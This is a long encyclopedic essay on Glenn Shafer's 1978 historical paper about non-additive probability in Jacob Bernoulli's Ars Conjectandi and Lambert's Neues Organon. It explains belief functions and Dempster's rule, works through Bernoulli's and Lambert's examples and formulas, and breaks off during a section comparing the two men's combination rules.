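# Glenn Shafer on non-additive probability in Jacob Bernoulli and Lambert

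## Glenn Shafer, belief functions and the 1978 paper

Glenn Shafer (born 1946) is an American statistician who writes on the history and philosophy of probability. According to the *Curriculum Vitae for Glenn Shafer* (2025), he earned his doctorate at Princeton in 1973, taught at Princeton, the University of Kansas and Rutgers University, and retired from teaching in 2025. He is best known for Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for turning evidence into numerical degrees of belief, which he developed from the work of the Harvard statistician Arthur Dempster.

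In 1978 Shafer published *Non-Additive Probabilities in the Work of Bernoulli and Lambert*, a long article in the *Archive for History of Exact Sciences*. Jacob Bernoulli (1654–1705) was a mathematician in Basel whose *Ars Conjectandi* ("The Art of Conjecturing") was published posthumously in 1713. Johann Heinrich Lambert (1728–1777) was a largely self-made scholar from Mulhouse, in Alsace, who published a treatise on logic, the *Neues Organon*, in 1764. Bernoulli's book is best known for the law of large numbers, the theorem that in a long run of trials the frequency of an outcome will very probably lie close to its chance. Shafer focused instead on how the two men used probability. He argued that both used it to measure how certain we are of a thing, and that for both, the probabilities of a thing and its contrary could add up to less than one. Both also had rules for combining the probabilities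 that separate arguments yield. Shafer added that Lambert's rule is a special case of Dempster's rule, on which Dempster–Shafer theory rests.

The claim is better supported for Lambert, who wrote openly that part of the probability may remain undetermined. Bernoulli only gave rules that lead to non-additive probabilities, and he did not comment on this. Pierre Prevost and Simon Lhulier praised Lambert's rule in a 1797 memoir, and Shafer knew of no later reference to the non-additivity before his own in 1972.

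### Why chances add

Probability in modern textbooks obeys three axioms. The impossible event has probability 0, the full set of possible outcomes has probability 1, and for any two events A and B that cannot both happen,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The third axiom is additivity. A proposition and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.3 to rain must therefore assign 0.7 to no rain.

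Shafer accepted this for aleatory probability but denied it for epistemic probability. An aleatory probability, or chance, is a feature of the world, such as the tendency of a die to fall on a given face, which is seen in how often it does so. An epistemic probability concerns our knowledge and measures how certain we are of a proposition, or how strongly our evidence supports it. The proposition may be about something that happens only once.

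Chances must add because frequencies do. If 98 of 600 throws of a die come up two and 103 come up three, then exactly 201 come up two or three. As the number of throws grows, the frequencies settle near the chances, so the chances must add as well. The chances of an event and its opposite must likewise add to one, since every throw either comes up two or does not.

Nothing similar holds for evidence. A footprint under a window may be weak evidence that someone climbed in, but its weakness is not evidence that nobody did. Shafer held that epistemic probabilities bear no necessary relation to frequencies, so the argument for additivity does not apply to them. He did allow that if the chance of an outcome is all we know about it, our degree of certainty should presumably equal that chance and will then be additive. But we seldom know only the chance. For example, a bystander may have told us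 what a thrown die shows.

This removes one reason for additivity without giving a reason against it, and Shafer knew there were others. The strongest was the success of Bayesian inference, which Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the later eighteenth century. A Bayesian starts with probabilities for the possible values of an unknown chance and revises them as trials come in. The method depends on additive probabilities, so its usefulness became an argument for them. Some of its modern defenders went further and held that rationality requires additive beliefs. In *Two Theories of Probability*, Shafer (1981) replied that on their interpretation we would need, before any evidence arrives, a probability distribution that already includes a probability for that evidence, and that we usually cannot anticipate what we will learn. He concluded that in practice the Bayesian theory,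 like his own, is worth using only if it helps people organise their judgments.

That reply may not satisfy readers who find the argument from rationality convincing. They can accept every historical claim in the 1978 paper and still regard Bernoulli's and Lambert's numbers as early mistakes, because showing that able people once thought this way, and how they did it, doesn't establish that they were right.

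Applying the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" to Bernoulli also risks anachronism, since neither the words nor the sharp line between them belongs to his time. Shafer dated the modern distinction to the nineteenth century, when Siméon-Denis Poisson (1837) proposed to separate "chance" from "probability" and Antoine-Augustin Cournot (1843) wrote of objective and subjective probability. An older separation existed before about 1660, when medieval and Renaissance thinkers treated probability as an attribute of opinions and arguments, while the first mathematicians of dice and cards calculated chances without using the word. Antoine Arnauld joined the two in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, a widely read textbook, when he wrote of the "probability" of winning and losing in a game.

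Bernoulli inherited that connection and tried to generalize it. In Part IV of *Ars Conjectandi* he defined probability as a degree of certainty and tried to calculate it from arguments, using the methods Christiaan Huygens had devised for games. According to Shafer, the law of large numbers then undermined this project. Bernoulli offered it as a way to find the numbers to put into each argument, but his successors kept the theorem, dropped the theory of arguments, and came to think of every probability as a chance determined from frequencies.

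Shafer relied heavily on Ian Hacking's *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) for the period before Bernoulli. In a note added to the 2008 reprint of his paper, he wrote that several authors, including James Franklin, had since challenged Hacking on the notion of evidence before Pascal. Their challenge concerns this earlier history and does not affect the passages in Bernoulli and Lambert.

### Belief in three portions

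Dempster–Shafer theory replaces the additive probability with a belief function. For a single yes-or-no question the idea is simple. Think of your whole belief as one unit, and divide it into three portions:

- p, which the evidence commits to the proposition;
- q, which the evidence commits to its negation;
- r = 1 − p − q, which the evidence commits to neither.

None of p, q and r may be negative, so p + q can be at most 1. The portion r is the uncommitted belief, and an ordinary additive probability is the case r = 0. If p is positive and q is zero, there is evidence for the proposition and none against it. If both are positive, there is evidence on both sides. With no evidence at all, p and q are both zero and r is 1, whereas under an additive probability p and q must still sum to 1. In Shafer's view, full additivity is unusual because it arises only when there is very strong evidence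 on both sides. Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, attached the same triple to every assertion and called r the probability of "don't know".

Suppose a witness whom you trust to degree 0.6 reports that a bridge is closed. If she is reliable, the bridge is closed. If she is not, her report is no evidence either way. Her report therefore gives you a belief of 0.6 that the bridge is closed and a belief of 0 that it is open, with 0.4 uncommitted. If the 0.6 were an additive probability, you would have to assign the remaining 0.4 to the bridge being open, even though you have no evidence that it is.

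Shafer applied this to his own house in Kansas, which earlier owners had built in stages, and asked which part was the oldest. An elderly neighbour recalled, hesitantly, that the house had once been the office of a small quarry. Shafer gave that report a belief of 0.2 and its denial a belief of zero. He also gave a belief of 0.8 to the proposition that a certain partition was the original outside wall. The 0.8 was the share of his belief that he was willing to commit, given his imperfect understanding of how people enlarge houses. The remaining 0.2 was not an estimate of how often builders replace such walls when enlarging a house. He could hardly estimate that frequency, and his guess would have been much lower. The 0.8 is an epistemic probability that is not based on a frequency, and one can fairly ask how anyone would check it. Shafer answered that such numbers are ultimately a product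 of judgment.

When a question has more than two possible answers, one may also commit belief to a group of answers without dividing it among them. Evidence that a burglary was an inside job might justify a belief of 0.7 that one of the two servants did it, but no belief that either servant in particular did. The degree of belief in a group is the sum of all belief committed to that group or to any part of it.

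The other half of the theory is Dempster's rule, which combines belief functions from independent bodies of evidence. The rule pairs every portion of belief from the first body of evidence with every portion from the second and multiplies the two. Each product goes to whatever the pair jointly supports, so belief in the proposition paired with uncommitted belief counts for the proposition, and two uncommitted portions leave their product uncommitted. The rule discards pairs that contradict each other and scales up the remaining products until they sum to one. Independence requires that the uncertainties in the two bodies of evidence be distinct, and whether they are is again a matter of judgment.

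In a series of articles between 1966 and 1969, Dempster had presented his numbers as lower and upper probabilities, not as degrees of belief in this plain sense. For the witness on the bridge, the lower probability is 0.6 and the upper probability is 1 (1 − q). Shafer thought it a muddle to suppose that the true probability lies somewhere in between. A chance can lie unknown between two bounds because it is a fact about the world. But an epistemic probability describes what we know, so an unknown one would be an unknown feature of our own knowledge, which he called a contradiction in terms. He wanted to drop the bounds and treat 0.6 as the degree of belief itself, and he found this straightforward reading in Bernoulli and Lambert.

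### The order of events

What it means to call Bernoulli and Lambert "roots" of the theory of belief functions depends partly on whether Shafer first found non-additive probability in their work. Shafer (2016) gives fairly exact dates in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, a memoir for the anniversary of his first book.

Shafer was already interested in the history of probability as a graduate student, and attended F. N. David's course on it at Berkeley in the spring of 1970. In the spring of 1971 he took Dempster's course on statistical inference at Harvard. That summer he began studying Dempster's articles intensively, which others had told him were deep and hard to understand. By the fall he had moved to Princeton, and his attention had shifted from Dempster's statistical methods to the calculus of belief inside them. His dissertation was "more or less finished" by the summer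 of 1972. In it he renamed Dempster's lower probabilities degrees of belief, gave axioms for belief functions, and set out Dempster's rule in general form.

Shafer joined Ivo Schneider's seminar on the history of probability only after this, in the fall of 1972, when Schneider was a visiting historian of science at Princeton. Through the seminar he learned of Bing Sung's English translation of Part IV of *Ars Conjectandi*, where he first encountered Bernoulli's non-additive probabilities. He submitted his dissertation in May 1973 and published the book in 1976. The historical paper, which he had been thinking about since the seminar, followed in 1978.

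So the main parts of the theory were in place before Shafer knew that Bernoulli had calculated anything of the sort. Its axioms and its rule do not come from a reading of eighteenth-century texts, and its validity does not depend on them. But Shafer came to those texts with a finished theory and a strong wish to see it there, which is a good reason to check his reading line by line. In *Two Theories of Probability* he was suitably modest, writing that the theory first appears in Dempster's work of the 1960s and that it "echoes" Bernoulli and Lambert.

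In the memoir, Shafer explains how he arrived at the idea of distributing belief. He cites Bernoulli's remark that probability differs from certainty as a part differs from the whole, along with a similar thought from the nineteenth-century logician William Donkin, and recalls that he took this way of speaking seriously when most statisticians would have thought it naive. He does not say when he first read Bernoulli's remark, but it is famous, and he may well have known it while writing the dissertation. If so, Bernoulli's general picture of probability, though not his non-additive calculations, had some part in the theory's beginnings. Shafer wrote *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) after the seminar, but its preface traces the work to Dempster's course and to a talk on Dempster's articles that the chairman of the Princeton department had suggested in the fall of 1971. Shafer describes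 the book there as a reinterpretation of Dempster.

A second possible route is through Dempster himself. Sung made the translation while working with Dempster at Harvard, and Dempster wrote its preface, dated 12 February 1966, just as his own articles on upper and lower probabilities were beginning to appear. *Translations from James Bernoulli* (Sung 1966) contains the whole of Part IV, including the rules for combining arguments, so Dempster had access to those rules at the time.

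Nothing in Dempster's preface suggests that they interested him. Most of it covers what Bernoulli proved about the law of large numbers, how crude his numerical bound was, and how Abraham de Moivre and Laplace improved on it. Dempster presents Bernoulli as the founder of the broad school of statistics, including R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, that draws inferences from sampling distributions. He gives the early chapters of Part IV one short paragraph, in which he mentions that probabilities are degrees of certainty, praises the exposition as "vigorous, original and colorful", and moves on to Bernoulli's difficulty in counting and weighing all the proofs for and against an outcome, which led Bernoulli to repeated trials. Dempster does not mention probabilities that fail to add to one or the combination of arguments.

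Dempster does dwell on one question, whether a probability statement that holds before sampling still holds once the sample is known. Fisher held that it does in his "fiducial" argument, and Shafer traces Dempster's upper and lower probabilities to Dempster's struggle with that argument. Bernoulli was thus relevant to Dempster's concerns in 1966, but through his famous theorem. The preface is short, so what it leaves out proves little. Still, Shafer, who knew Dempster well and corresponded with him throughout, never suggests that Dempster took his rule from Bernoulli, and he presents the likeness between them as his own discovery. Shafer also used the translation, working from preliminary versions by Sung and Thomas Drucker for the passages from *Ars Conjectandi* in the 1978 paper.

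## Bernoulli's arguments: the silent brother and the murder in the crowd

Bernoulli begins Part IV of *The Art of Conjecturing* (the title of Edith Dudley Sylla's English translation) by distinguishing two senses of certainty. Everything that exists or will exist is fully certain in itself, because God has foreseen and decreed it. Certainty in relation to us is the measure of our knowledge, and it varies. The position, speed and distance of a die as it leaves the thrower's hand determine how it will fall. We call the fall contingent only because we don't know these things well enough to calculate it, and people had to call eclipses contingent for the same reason before astronomy matured.

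Bernoulli treated probability as literally a fraction of this second kind of certainty. If full certainty consists of five parts, three for an event and two against it, the event has 3/5 of certainty. Bernoulli called a thing morally certain when its probability is nearly the whole of certainty, such as 999/1000, and he wanted magistrates to fix the threshold so that judges would have a standard.

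Bernoulli holds that probabilities come from arguments, and that one must weigh the arguments on both sides. Chapter 2 considers whether we can declare a friend dead when he has been abroad for twenty years without sending word. The arguments for his death are his silence, the dangers of travel, his age, and an inheritance that gave him good reason to write. On the other side, Bernoulli notes that the man was lazy, hated holding a pen and despised his friends, that he may be a captive, that his letters may have gone down with a ship, and that others have come home safe after longer absences. Most of these replies explain why a living man might be silent, so they weaken the argument for his death without giving much reason to think him alive. Bernoulli nevertheless lists them all as arguments that he is alive.

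### How an argument can fail

In chapter 3, Bernoulli discusses the arguments themselves. His word is *argumentum*, which Sung translates as "proof" and Shafer as "argument". An argument may be contingent in two ways. It may or may not exist, and if it exists, it may or may not prove the thing. In the 1978 paper, reprinted with his later notes in Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007), Shafer suggests thinking of an argument as premises and a conclusion. The argument exists contingently if the premises might be false, and it proves contingently if the conclusion might not follow from them.

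Bernoulli's example is his own brother, who has not written for a long time. There are three possible reasons:

- Laziness. Bernoulli knows that his brother is lazy, so this argument exists necessarily. It proves contingently, since a lazy man may still write.
- Death. The brother may well be alive, so this argument exists contingently. It proves necessarily, since a dead man cannot write.
- Business. He may or may not have any, and if he has, it may or may not keep him from writing. This argument is contingent in both ways.

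Bernoulli's second distinction, between mixed and pure arguments, concerns what happens when an argument fails. Someone in a rowdy crowd stabs a man, and trustworthy witnesses at a distance see that the killer is wearing a black cloak. Gracchus and three others in the crowd are wearing black. The cloak is a mixed argument. In one case out of four it proves that Gracchus is guilty, and in the other three it proves him innocent, because one of the other men did it. Later, under questioning, Gracchus turns pale. His pallor is a pure argument. If it comes from a guilty conscience, it proves his guilt, but if it comes from something else, it proves nothing, since a murderer can turn pale for other reasons.

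Bernoulli put numbers on arguments by borrowing Huygens's rule for valuing a gambler's prospects, which multiplies each prize by the number of cases that yield it, adds the products, and divides by the total number of cases. *The expectation Pass* (1995), a history of how the mathematics of the probable emerged in the seventeenth century, puts this notion of expectation at the centre of its account. In Bernoulli's version the prize is certainty, which has a value of 1. Suppose an argument exists in b of a cases and fails to exist in the other c, and that when it exists, it proves the thing in β of α cases and does not prove it in the other γ. All cases must be equally easy, so one that happens three times as easily as the others counts as three. An argument that exists contingently and proves necessarily then has the value (b·1 + c·0)/a = b/a. The other values follow in the same way.

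| The argument | Certainty of the thing | Certainty of the contrary, if mixed |
|---|---|---|
| exists contingently, proves necessarily | b/a | none given |
| exists necessarily, proves contingently | β/α | γ/α |
| exists and proves contingently | bβ/aα | bγ/aα |

The two values in the middle row add to one, because β + γ = α. Those in the bottom row add to b/a, which is less than one whenever the argument might not exist. Bernoulli assumed that the witnesses in the crowd were trustworthy. If we suppose instead that they saw the cloak properly in only half the cases, then the probability from the cloak is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 for Gracchus's guilt and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 for his innocence, with the remaining 1/2 assigned to neither.

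### Combining the arguments

Bernoulli gave separate rules for different mixtures of arguments. With pure arguments for the same thing, each new one decides some of the cases and leaves the rest to the arguments already in hand. Suppose that Gracchus's pallor proves his guilt in half the cases, and that a bloodstained sword in his house, another pure argument, proves it in a third. The sword settles one third of the cases. In the remaining two thirds the pallor still proves half, which adds another third, so the two arguments together give 2/3. In general, pure arguments worth p₁, p₂, … and so on give

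1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

The result falls short of certainty only by the share of cases in which every argument fails.

For mixed arguments Bernoulli multiplied the ratios of proving to disproving cases. Two mixed arguments that each favour a thing by three to one favour it together by nine to one, so its probability is 9/10 and that of its contrary 1/10. If the separate probabilities are p₁, p₂, … for the thing and q₁, q₂, … against it, the combined probability is

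p₁p₂… / (p₁p₂… + q₁q₂…).

Bernoulli thought the rule evident enough to need no derivation. Shafer points out that after Laplace one could construct a Bayesian argument for it, at least where the arguments are the reports of different witnesses, but that crediting Bernoulli with one would be a gross anachronism.

When some arguments are pure and others mixed, Bernoulli applies the pure ones first and uses the mixed ones to divide whatever the pure ones leave undecided. He put no number on the pallor, but if we again take it as 1/2, it proves Gracchus guilty in half the cases. In the other half, the cloak gives guilt a probability of 1/4. The total is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. On this rule a mixed argument can never pull the probability below what the pure arguments gave. Even if the mixed argument proved Gracchus innocent, the probability of his guilt would still be 1/2. The Victorian historian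 of probability Isaac Todhunter called the formula inaccurate for this reason, in a remark that Sung reproduces in a footnote. Lambert had already replaced the rule in 1764. Before Shafer's paper appeared, the philosopher Hacking (1974) proposed the disagreement between Bernoulli and Lambert as a test case for any theory of how different kinds of evidence combine. He observed in *Combined Evidence* that modern probability theory can combine evidence of one kind, but that there had been little study of how different kinds interact.

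Bernoulli's last rule covers pure arguments on opposite sides, where one weighs each side separately and then compares them. He noted that if the arguments are strong, both sides may come out well above half. For example, a thing might have 2/3 of certainty and its contrary 3/4. Both are then probable, but the thing is less probable than its contrary, in the ratio of 8 to 9. The two values add to 17/12, and Bernoulli did not adjust them to add to 1.

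After giving the rules, Bernoulli warned that anyone who applies them carelessly will make bad mistakes, because two arguments that look distinct may be one. Suppose the witnesses also saw that the murderer had red hair, and that Gracchus is one of three red-haired men in the crowd. The ratio of guilt to innocence is 1 to 3 from the cloak and 1 to 2 from the hair. Under the mixed rule, these multiply to 1 to 6, so the probability of guilt is 1/7. But if neither of the other red-haired men wore black, only Gracchus fits the description, and he is certainly guilty.

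The mistake comes from reducing each clue to a probability that Gracchus is guilty before combining the clues. Once the cloak evidence is recorded as "1/4 guilty, 3/4 innocent", we can't tell which other men it implicated. With belief functions, we can use the cloak to assign all our belief to the four men in black as a group, and the hair to assign all of it to the three with red hair. Since Gracchus is the only man in both groups, Dempster's rule gives his guilt a belief of 1. More generally, Shafer points out that Bernoulli could combine probabilities only for a proposition and its negation, whereas Dempster's rule works with larger collections of propositions. He doubts, though, that anyone will improve on Bernoulli's practical advice to distinguish arguments carefully.

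Bernoulli's other example of the danger is a contract that may carry a false date. A notary signed it, and hardly one notary in fifty would risk such a fraud, so the contract seems to have a probability of about 49/50 of being authentic. But this notary has a terrible reputation, stood to profit, and has certified absurdities, such as a loan of 10,000 gold pieces from a man who barely owned 100. These arguments make the fraud morally certain, with a probability of about 999/1000. Setting 49/50 against 999/1000 would make the two sides nearly equal. Bernoulli rejected that comparison because the evidence that this man is the dishonest fiftieth notary also invalidates the argument from the honesty of the other forty-nine.

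### Where the numbers were to come from

The rules are useless without numbers of cases. The inventors of games of chance fixed those numbers on purpose, but Bernoulli wrote in chapter 4 that no one can count the diseases that attack the human body or say how much more easily one of them kills than another. We may still learn from observation what we cannot work out beforehand. If 200 out of 300 men of Titius's age and constitution died within ten years, we may conclude that there are twice as many cases in which Titius dies within the decade as cases in which he survives it.

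More observations make such a conclusion safer. Bernoulli asked whether they make it safer without limit, or whether our certainty of having found the true ratio might never pass, say, 3/4, however many observations we made. His answer, the law of large numbers, was that there is no such ceiling, provided we are content to place the ratio between two limits. In his worked example, the true ratio of favourable to unfavourable cases is 3 to 2, so 3/5 of the cases are favourable. After 25,550 observations, the observed fraction is more than a thousand times as likely to lie between 29/50 and 31/50 as outside them, which meets the standard of 999/1000 for moral certainty.

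Using the theorem, a judge who wanted to know how strongly pallor indicates guilt would study many people who turned pale under questioning and count how often a guilty conscience was the cause. Those counts would supply β and α, and the rules of chapter 3 would then combine the pallor with the cloak. The judge needs frequencies only for the separate argument from pallor, not for a long series of murders just like this one, with the same cloaks and the same suspect. Shafer thinks this cruder procedure, which treats all the evidence as a single argument, is hopeless in most practical matters because cases alike in every relevant respect don't exist.

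Leibniz had doubts even about the original plan. Beeley, in *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi*, describes the objections Leibniz put to Bernoulli in letters from 1703 on. Drawing on his experience as a lawyer and diplomat, Leibniz held that the same circumstances seldom recur, so one case can rarely serve as a model for another. He also thought that legal and political questions call less for calculation than for a full survey of the circumstances. Bernoulli replied that legal questions need both, and he asked Leibniz for cases on which he could try his methods. In October 1703 he told Leibniz that most of the book was finished but that the most important part, the application to civil, moral and economic affairs, was still missing. He died in August 1705 before completing it, and Part IV as we have it contains no example in which observed frequencies enter the rules for combining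 arguments.

### Are the probabilities non-additive?

The best evidence for Shafer's reading is the total of b/a, which follows from Bernoulli's own formulas. There is little doubt that he meant these numbers as probabilities, because he introduced them by promising to compute the degree of certainty, or probability, that an argument generates.

Bernoulli also seems to have deliberately left 2/3 and 3/4 unscaled. Two paragraphs earlier, in the rule for mixed arguments, he had turned a ratio into two probabilities that add to one, and the same step here would have given 8/17 and 9/17. Shafer gives a good reason for not rescaling. Suppose one pure argument proves 1/10 of a thing and another proves 1/100 of its contrary. Together they establish very little, yet rescaling would raise the probability of the thing to 10/11. Bernoulli's passage is also the closest he came to remarking on non-additivity,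 since he says outright that both sides may exceed one half. But values that add to more than one do not fit Shafer's own theory either.

For an argument that exists contingently and proves necessarily, Bernoulli gave the thing proved the value b/a but did not say what value its contrary gets. Shafer gives the contrary zero, which he calls "the only sensible answer". This is well founded for pure arguments like the pallor, because Bernoulli said that pallor from another source does not prove innocence. It is less secure for another of Bernoulli's examples, in which a player wins a prize if he throws seven with two dice. The throw of seven is an argument that exists contingently, in 6 cases out of 36, and proves the win necessarily, so the win gets 1/6. But the player does not win in the other 30 cases, so the sensible value for the contrary is surely 5/6. Shafer could answer that the other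 throws make up a second argument, for losing, and that the two values merely happen to add to one. Bernoulli did not say that, and he treated the seven as an ordinary argument of this kind.

Chapter 1 is harder to reconcile with non-additive probability. The 3/5 and 2/5 in its opening example add to one, but this is not a serious objection, since a theory that allows non-additive probabilities also allows additive ones. Bernoulli's definitions are a bigger problem. He called a thing morally impossible if its probability is so small that its failure is morally certain, pairing 1/1000 with 999/1000, and he called a thing impossible if it has no certainty at all, or infinitely little. Under the second definition, Gracchus's innocence would be impossible, because his pallor is a pure argument and gives his innocence no certainty, even though it proves his guilt in only half the cases. Shafer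 concedes that Bernoulli did not consistently see what his rules implied. Most likely, Bernoulli wrote the definitions with games in mind, where the probabilities of the two sides do add to one, and never went back to reconcile them with his rules.

One can also keep Bernoulli's numbers without using non-additive probability. The cases behind his formulas add up in the ordinary way, since in some the argument proves the thing, in some it proves the contrary, and in the rest it proves neither. The value b/a is then the ordinary probability that the argument succeeds as a proof, which is separate from the probability that the thing is true. Bernoulli's wording mostly counts against this reading, since he speaks of the probability of the thing. Yet at the start of chapter 4, in Sung's translation, he calls the probabilities "proportional" to the strengths of the proofs, which leaves a little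 room for the distinction.

Shay and Brazil (2018), in *The Force of Proof by Which any Argument Prevails*, develop this idea of a "probability of provability". They side with Shafer, whose insight they say "seems to be correct", though they find his analysis informal. They mainly criticize the logician Theodore Hailperin, who, on their account, multiplied the probability of an argument's premise by the probability that the premise implies the conclusion. They use the lazy brother as a counterexample. Bernoulli takes it as given that his brother is lazy and that no letter has come. If "laziness implies no letter" means only that either the brother is not lazy or no letter came, the implication is certainly true, and Hailperin's formula would give laziness the full force of proof. But Bernoulli also considered death and business as rival explanations, so he must have thought the force of laziness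 was less than 1. This is a fair point against Hailperin's formula as they describe it, but it doesn't affect whether the values for a thing and its contrary add to one.

In Shay and Brazil's own system, force of proof is a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of premise and conclusion. The numbers must meet a few conditions. For instance, strengthening the premise or weakening the conclusion never lowers the force of proof. But the values for a conclusion and its negation need not add to one. The system can accommodate Bernoulli's values of 2/3 for one side and 3/4 for the other, because it can keep the contradictory cases that Dempster's rule discards. If the two arguments are independent, both succeed in 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the cases. Counting these cases on both sides gives Bernoulli's figures and explains why they add to more than one. Shay and Brazil say that their system grew out of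 an "imaginative reading" of *Ars Conjectandi*. The system is good evidence that Bernoulli's rules for pure arguments can be made consistent, but much weaker evidence that he had worked out how.

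## Lambert's correction and its match with Dempster's rule

Lambert replaced Bernoulli's separate rules with a single rule for every kind of argument. He came from a poor family and had little formal schooling. According to Shafer, he became a broad-ranging scholar during ten years as tutor to a wealthy Swiss family, beginning in 1748. According to the biographical outline *Johann Heinrich Lambert*, his other writings on probability deal with a card-matching game, mortality, the duration of marriages and errors of observation.

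The *Neues Organon* was Lambert's first venture into philosophy. Aristotle's logical works are known as the *Organon*, Greek for "tool", and Lambert wanted to renew that logic and give it the rigour of mathematics. Thierry Martin (2006), in *Logique du probable de Jacques Bernoulli à J.-H. Lambert*, says that Lambert wrote the book between October 1762 and November 1763. The last of its four parts is about appearance and how to tell it from truth, and the fifth chapter of that part is titled "On the probable".

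Lambert began that chapter with events. Like Bernoulli, he distinguished probabilities that follow from the structure of a game from those found by counting cases, and he insisted that we count the cases as they occur, without selecting them. Where causes change too quickly for a stable ratio to appear, he held that we must reason from effects and circumstances. He then turned to his main subject, the probability of propositions. Aaron Wells (2024), in *Lambert on moral certainty and the justification of induction*, points out that Lambert thought the laws of nature deterministic but too complex for us to know fully. Lambert also distinguished probability, which needs objective grounds, from the hunch of a gambler who feels sure of winning. His probabilities therefore measure how strongly the evidence supports a proposition, which need not match how confident anyone feels.

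### Heaps of tickets

Lambert combined arguments by imagining a heap of tickets for each one. The share of tickets marked as valid in a heap equals the share of cases in which the argument is valid. A man named Cajus draws one ticket blindly from each heap.

If any one of the arguments would establish the conclusion by itself, they all fail only when every ticket drawn is unmarked, as in Bernoulli's rule for pure arguments. If half the tickets in one heap and a third of those in another are valid, the result is 2/3, as it was for the pallor and the sword. Lambert noted that if one heap contains only valid tickets, the other heaps are superfluous.

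The premises of a single conclusion work differently, because the conclusion follows only if all of them are correct. Cajus must now draw a valid ticket from every heap, and with the same two heaps the probability of this is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If he draws an unmarked ticket, the argument fails, but the conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

### Conclusions left undecided

Lambert worked this out for the syllogism "all A are B; C is A; therefore C is B." He weakened the two premises with fractions. "3/4 A are B" means that three quarters of the As have the property B. "C is 2/3 A" means that we have found that C has two thirds of the attributes that make something an A, weighted by importance, and do not yet know whether it has the rest.

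For example, suppose that three quarters of the coins from a certain mint are silver, and that a worn coin shows two thirds of the marks of that mint. Lambert multiplied the fractions to get a probability of 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 that the coin is silver and 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 that it is not. These add to 2/3. The remaining third covers the cases in which we cannot place the coin in that mint, and knowing what one mint produced does not help us with coins from elsewhere. Lambert wrote that the conclusion in those cases is "entirely undetermined".

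Shafer observes that this example mixes two sources of indeterminacy. We do not know whether the coin has the remaining marks, and even if we knew that it came from another mint, we could draw no conclusion about silver. He considers the second more fundamental. If the coin had a probability of 2/3 of coming from the mint and 1/3 of not coming from it, Lambert's method would still give 1/2 for silver and 1/6 against, a non-additive conclusion from additive premises.

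Lambert next allowed the first premise to be partly undetermined as well. He wrote *a* for affirmed, *e* for denied and *u* for undetermined, and gave an example in which the conclusion is 2/5 *a*, 3/20 *e* and 9/20 *u*. He explained these numbers in two ways. Out of twenty inferences of this kind, eight affirm the conclusion, three deny it and nine leave it open. Or, in a single case, we have eight reasons to affirm the conclusion, three to deny it and nine to draw no conclusion. Even in the first explanation, the numbers are how often the reasoning reaches each result, not how often the conclusion is true.

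Lambert made the general point in §212, writing that the degrees for affirming and denying a conclusion "do not always together form a whole". One must therefore allow for the undetermined part before inferring how improbable something is from how probable it is. In the coin example, Lambert treated the undetermined third as part of the result. A defender of additive probability could say instead that the probability of silver is an unknown number between 1/2 and 5/6, but Lambert did not suppose that there was such a number.

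### From two witnesses to a general rule

Lambert arrived at his rule of combination near the end of the chapter, in a discussion of testimony. A single witness, judged only on general intelligence and character, may deserve modest trust, so historians look for several. Lambert took a witness who, for every ten truths, tells three untruths and one lie. We should believe him in ten cases, disregard him in three, and believe the opposite of what he says in one. For a second witness, the corresponding numbers are 12, 5 and 2.

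Suppose the two give the same report. There are 14 × 19 = 266 combinations of cases:

- In 120 we should believe both witnesses, and in 86 we should believe one and disregard the other. These 206 support the report.
- In 13 we should believe the opposite on the word of one or both, with nothing on the other side.
- In 15 we should disregard both.
- In 32 we would have to believe the report because of one witness and its opposite because of the other.

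Lambert struck out the last group as impossible, leaving 234 combinations. The report then has a probability of 206/234, or about 0.88, compared with 0.71 from the first witness alone and 0.63 from the second. Its opposite has about 0.06, and about 0.06 is undetermined. If the second witness contradicts the first, we swap his 12 and his 2. The probability of the first witness's report then falls to about 0.53, its opposite has 0.37, and 0.10 is undetermined.

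A fully credible witness overrides anyone less credible. Such witnesses mattered to Lambert because he held, as Wells shows, that testimony alone can sometimes give complete certainty. If two fully credible witnesses contradict each other, every term in the formula is zero. Lambert concluded from this that such a case never occurs.

He then remarked in passing that the formula also works for arguments, provided they are independent. Let the first argument prove a proposition in a share p₁ of its cases, prove the contrary in q₁ and prove nothing in r₁, and let p₂, q₂ and r₂ be the shares for the second. Each set of three adds to one. Pairing every share with every other gives nine products:

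| | Second proves it | Second proves the contrary | Second proves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proves it | p₁p₂, for | p₁q₂, impossible | p₁r₂, for |
| First proves the contrary | q₁p₂, impossible | q₁q₂, against | q₁r₂, against |
| First proves nothing | r₁p₂, for | r₁q₂, against | r₁r₂, undetermined |

The nine products add to one. Striking out the two impossible ones leaves 1 − p₁q₂ − q₁p₂, and we divide by this so that the rest add to one again. The proposition therefore gets

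(p₁p₂ + p₁r₂ + r₁p₂) / (1 − p₁q₂ − q₁p₂),

its negation gets

(q₁q₂ + q₁r₂ + r₁q₂) / (1 − p₁q₂ − q₁p₂),

and r₁r₂ / (1 − p₁q₂ − q₁p₂) remains undetermined. Dempster's rule has exactly these steps: pair the portions of belief, multiply, discard contradictions and rescale. For one yes-or-no question, the two rules are identical.

Bernoulli's rules for arguments of a single kind follow from the formula. If both arguments are pure and on the same side, q₁ and q₂ are zero, so there is nothing to strike out and the result is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If both are mixed, r₁ and r₂ are zero, and the result is p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + q₁q₂). One mixed argument is enough to make the combined probabilities additive, because r₁r₂ is zero if either factor is.

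### The cloak, the pallor and the conflict

Lambert rejected Bernoulli's rule for combining a pure argument with a mixed one because it keeps the full value of the pure argument even when the mixed one completely proves the contrary. He traced the error to Bernoulli's counting every case in which the pure argument succeeds, including those in which the mixed argument proves the opposite.

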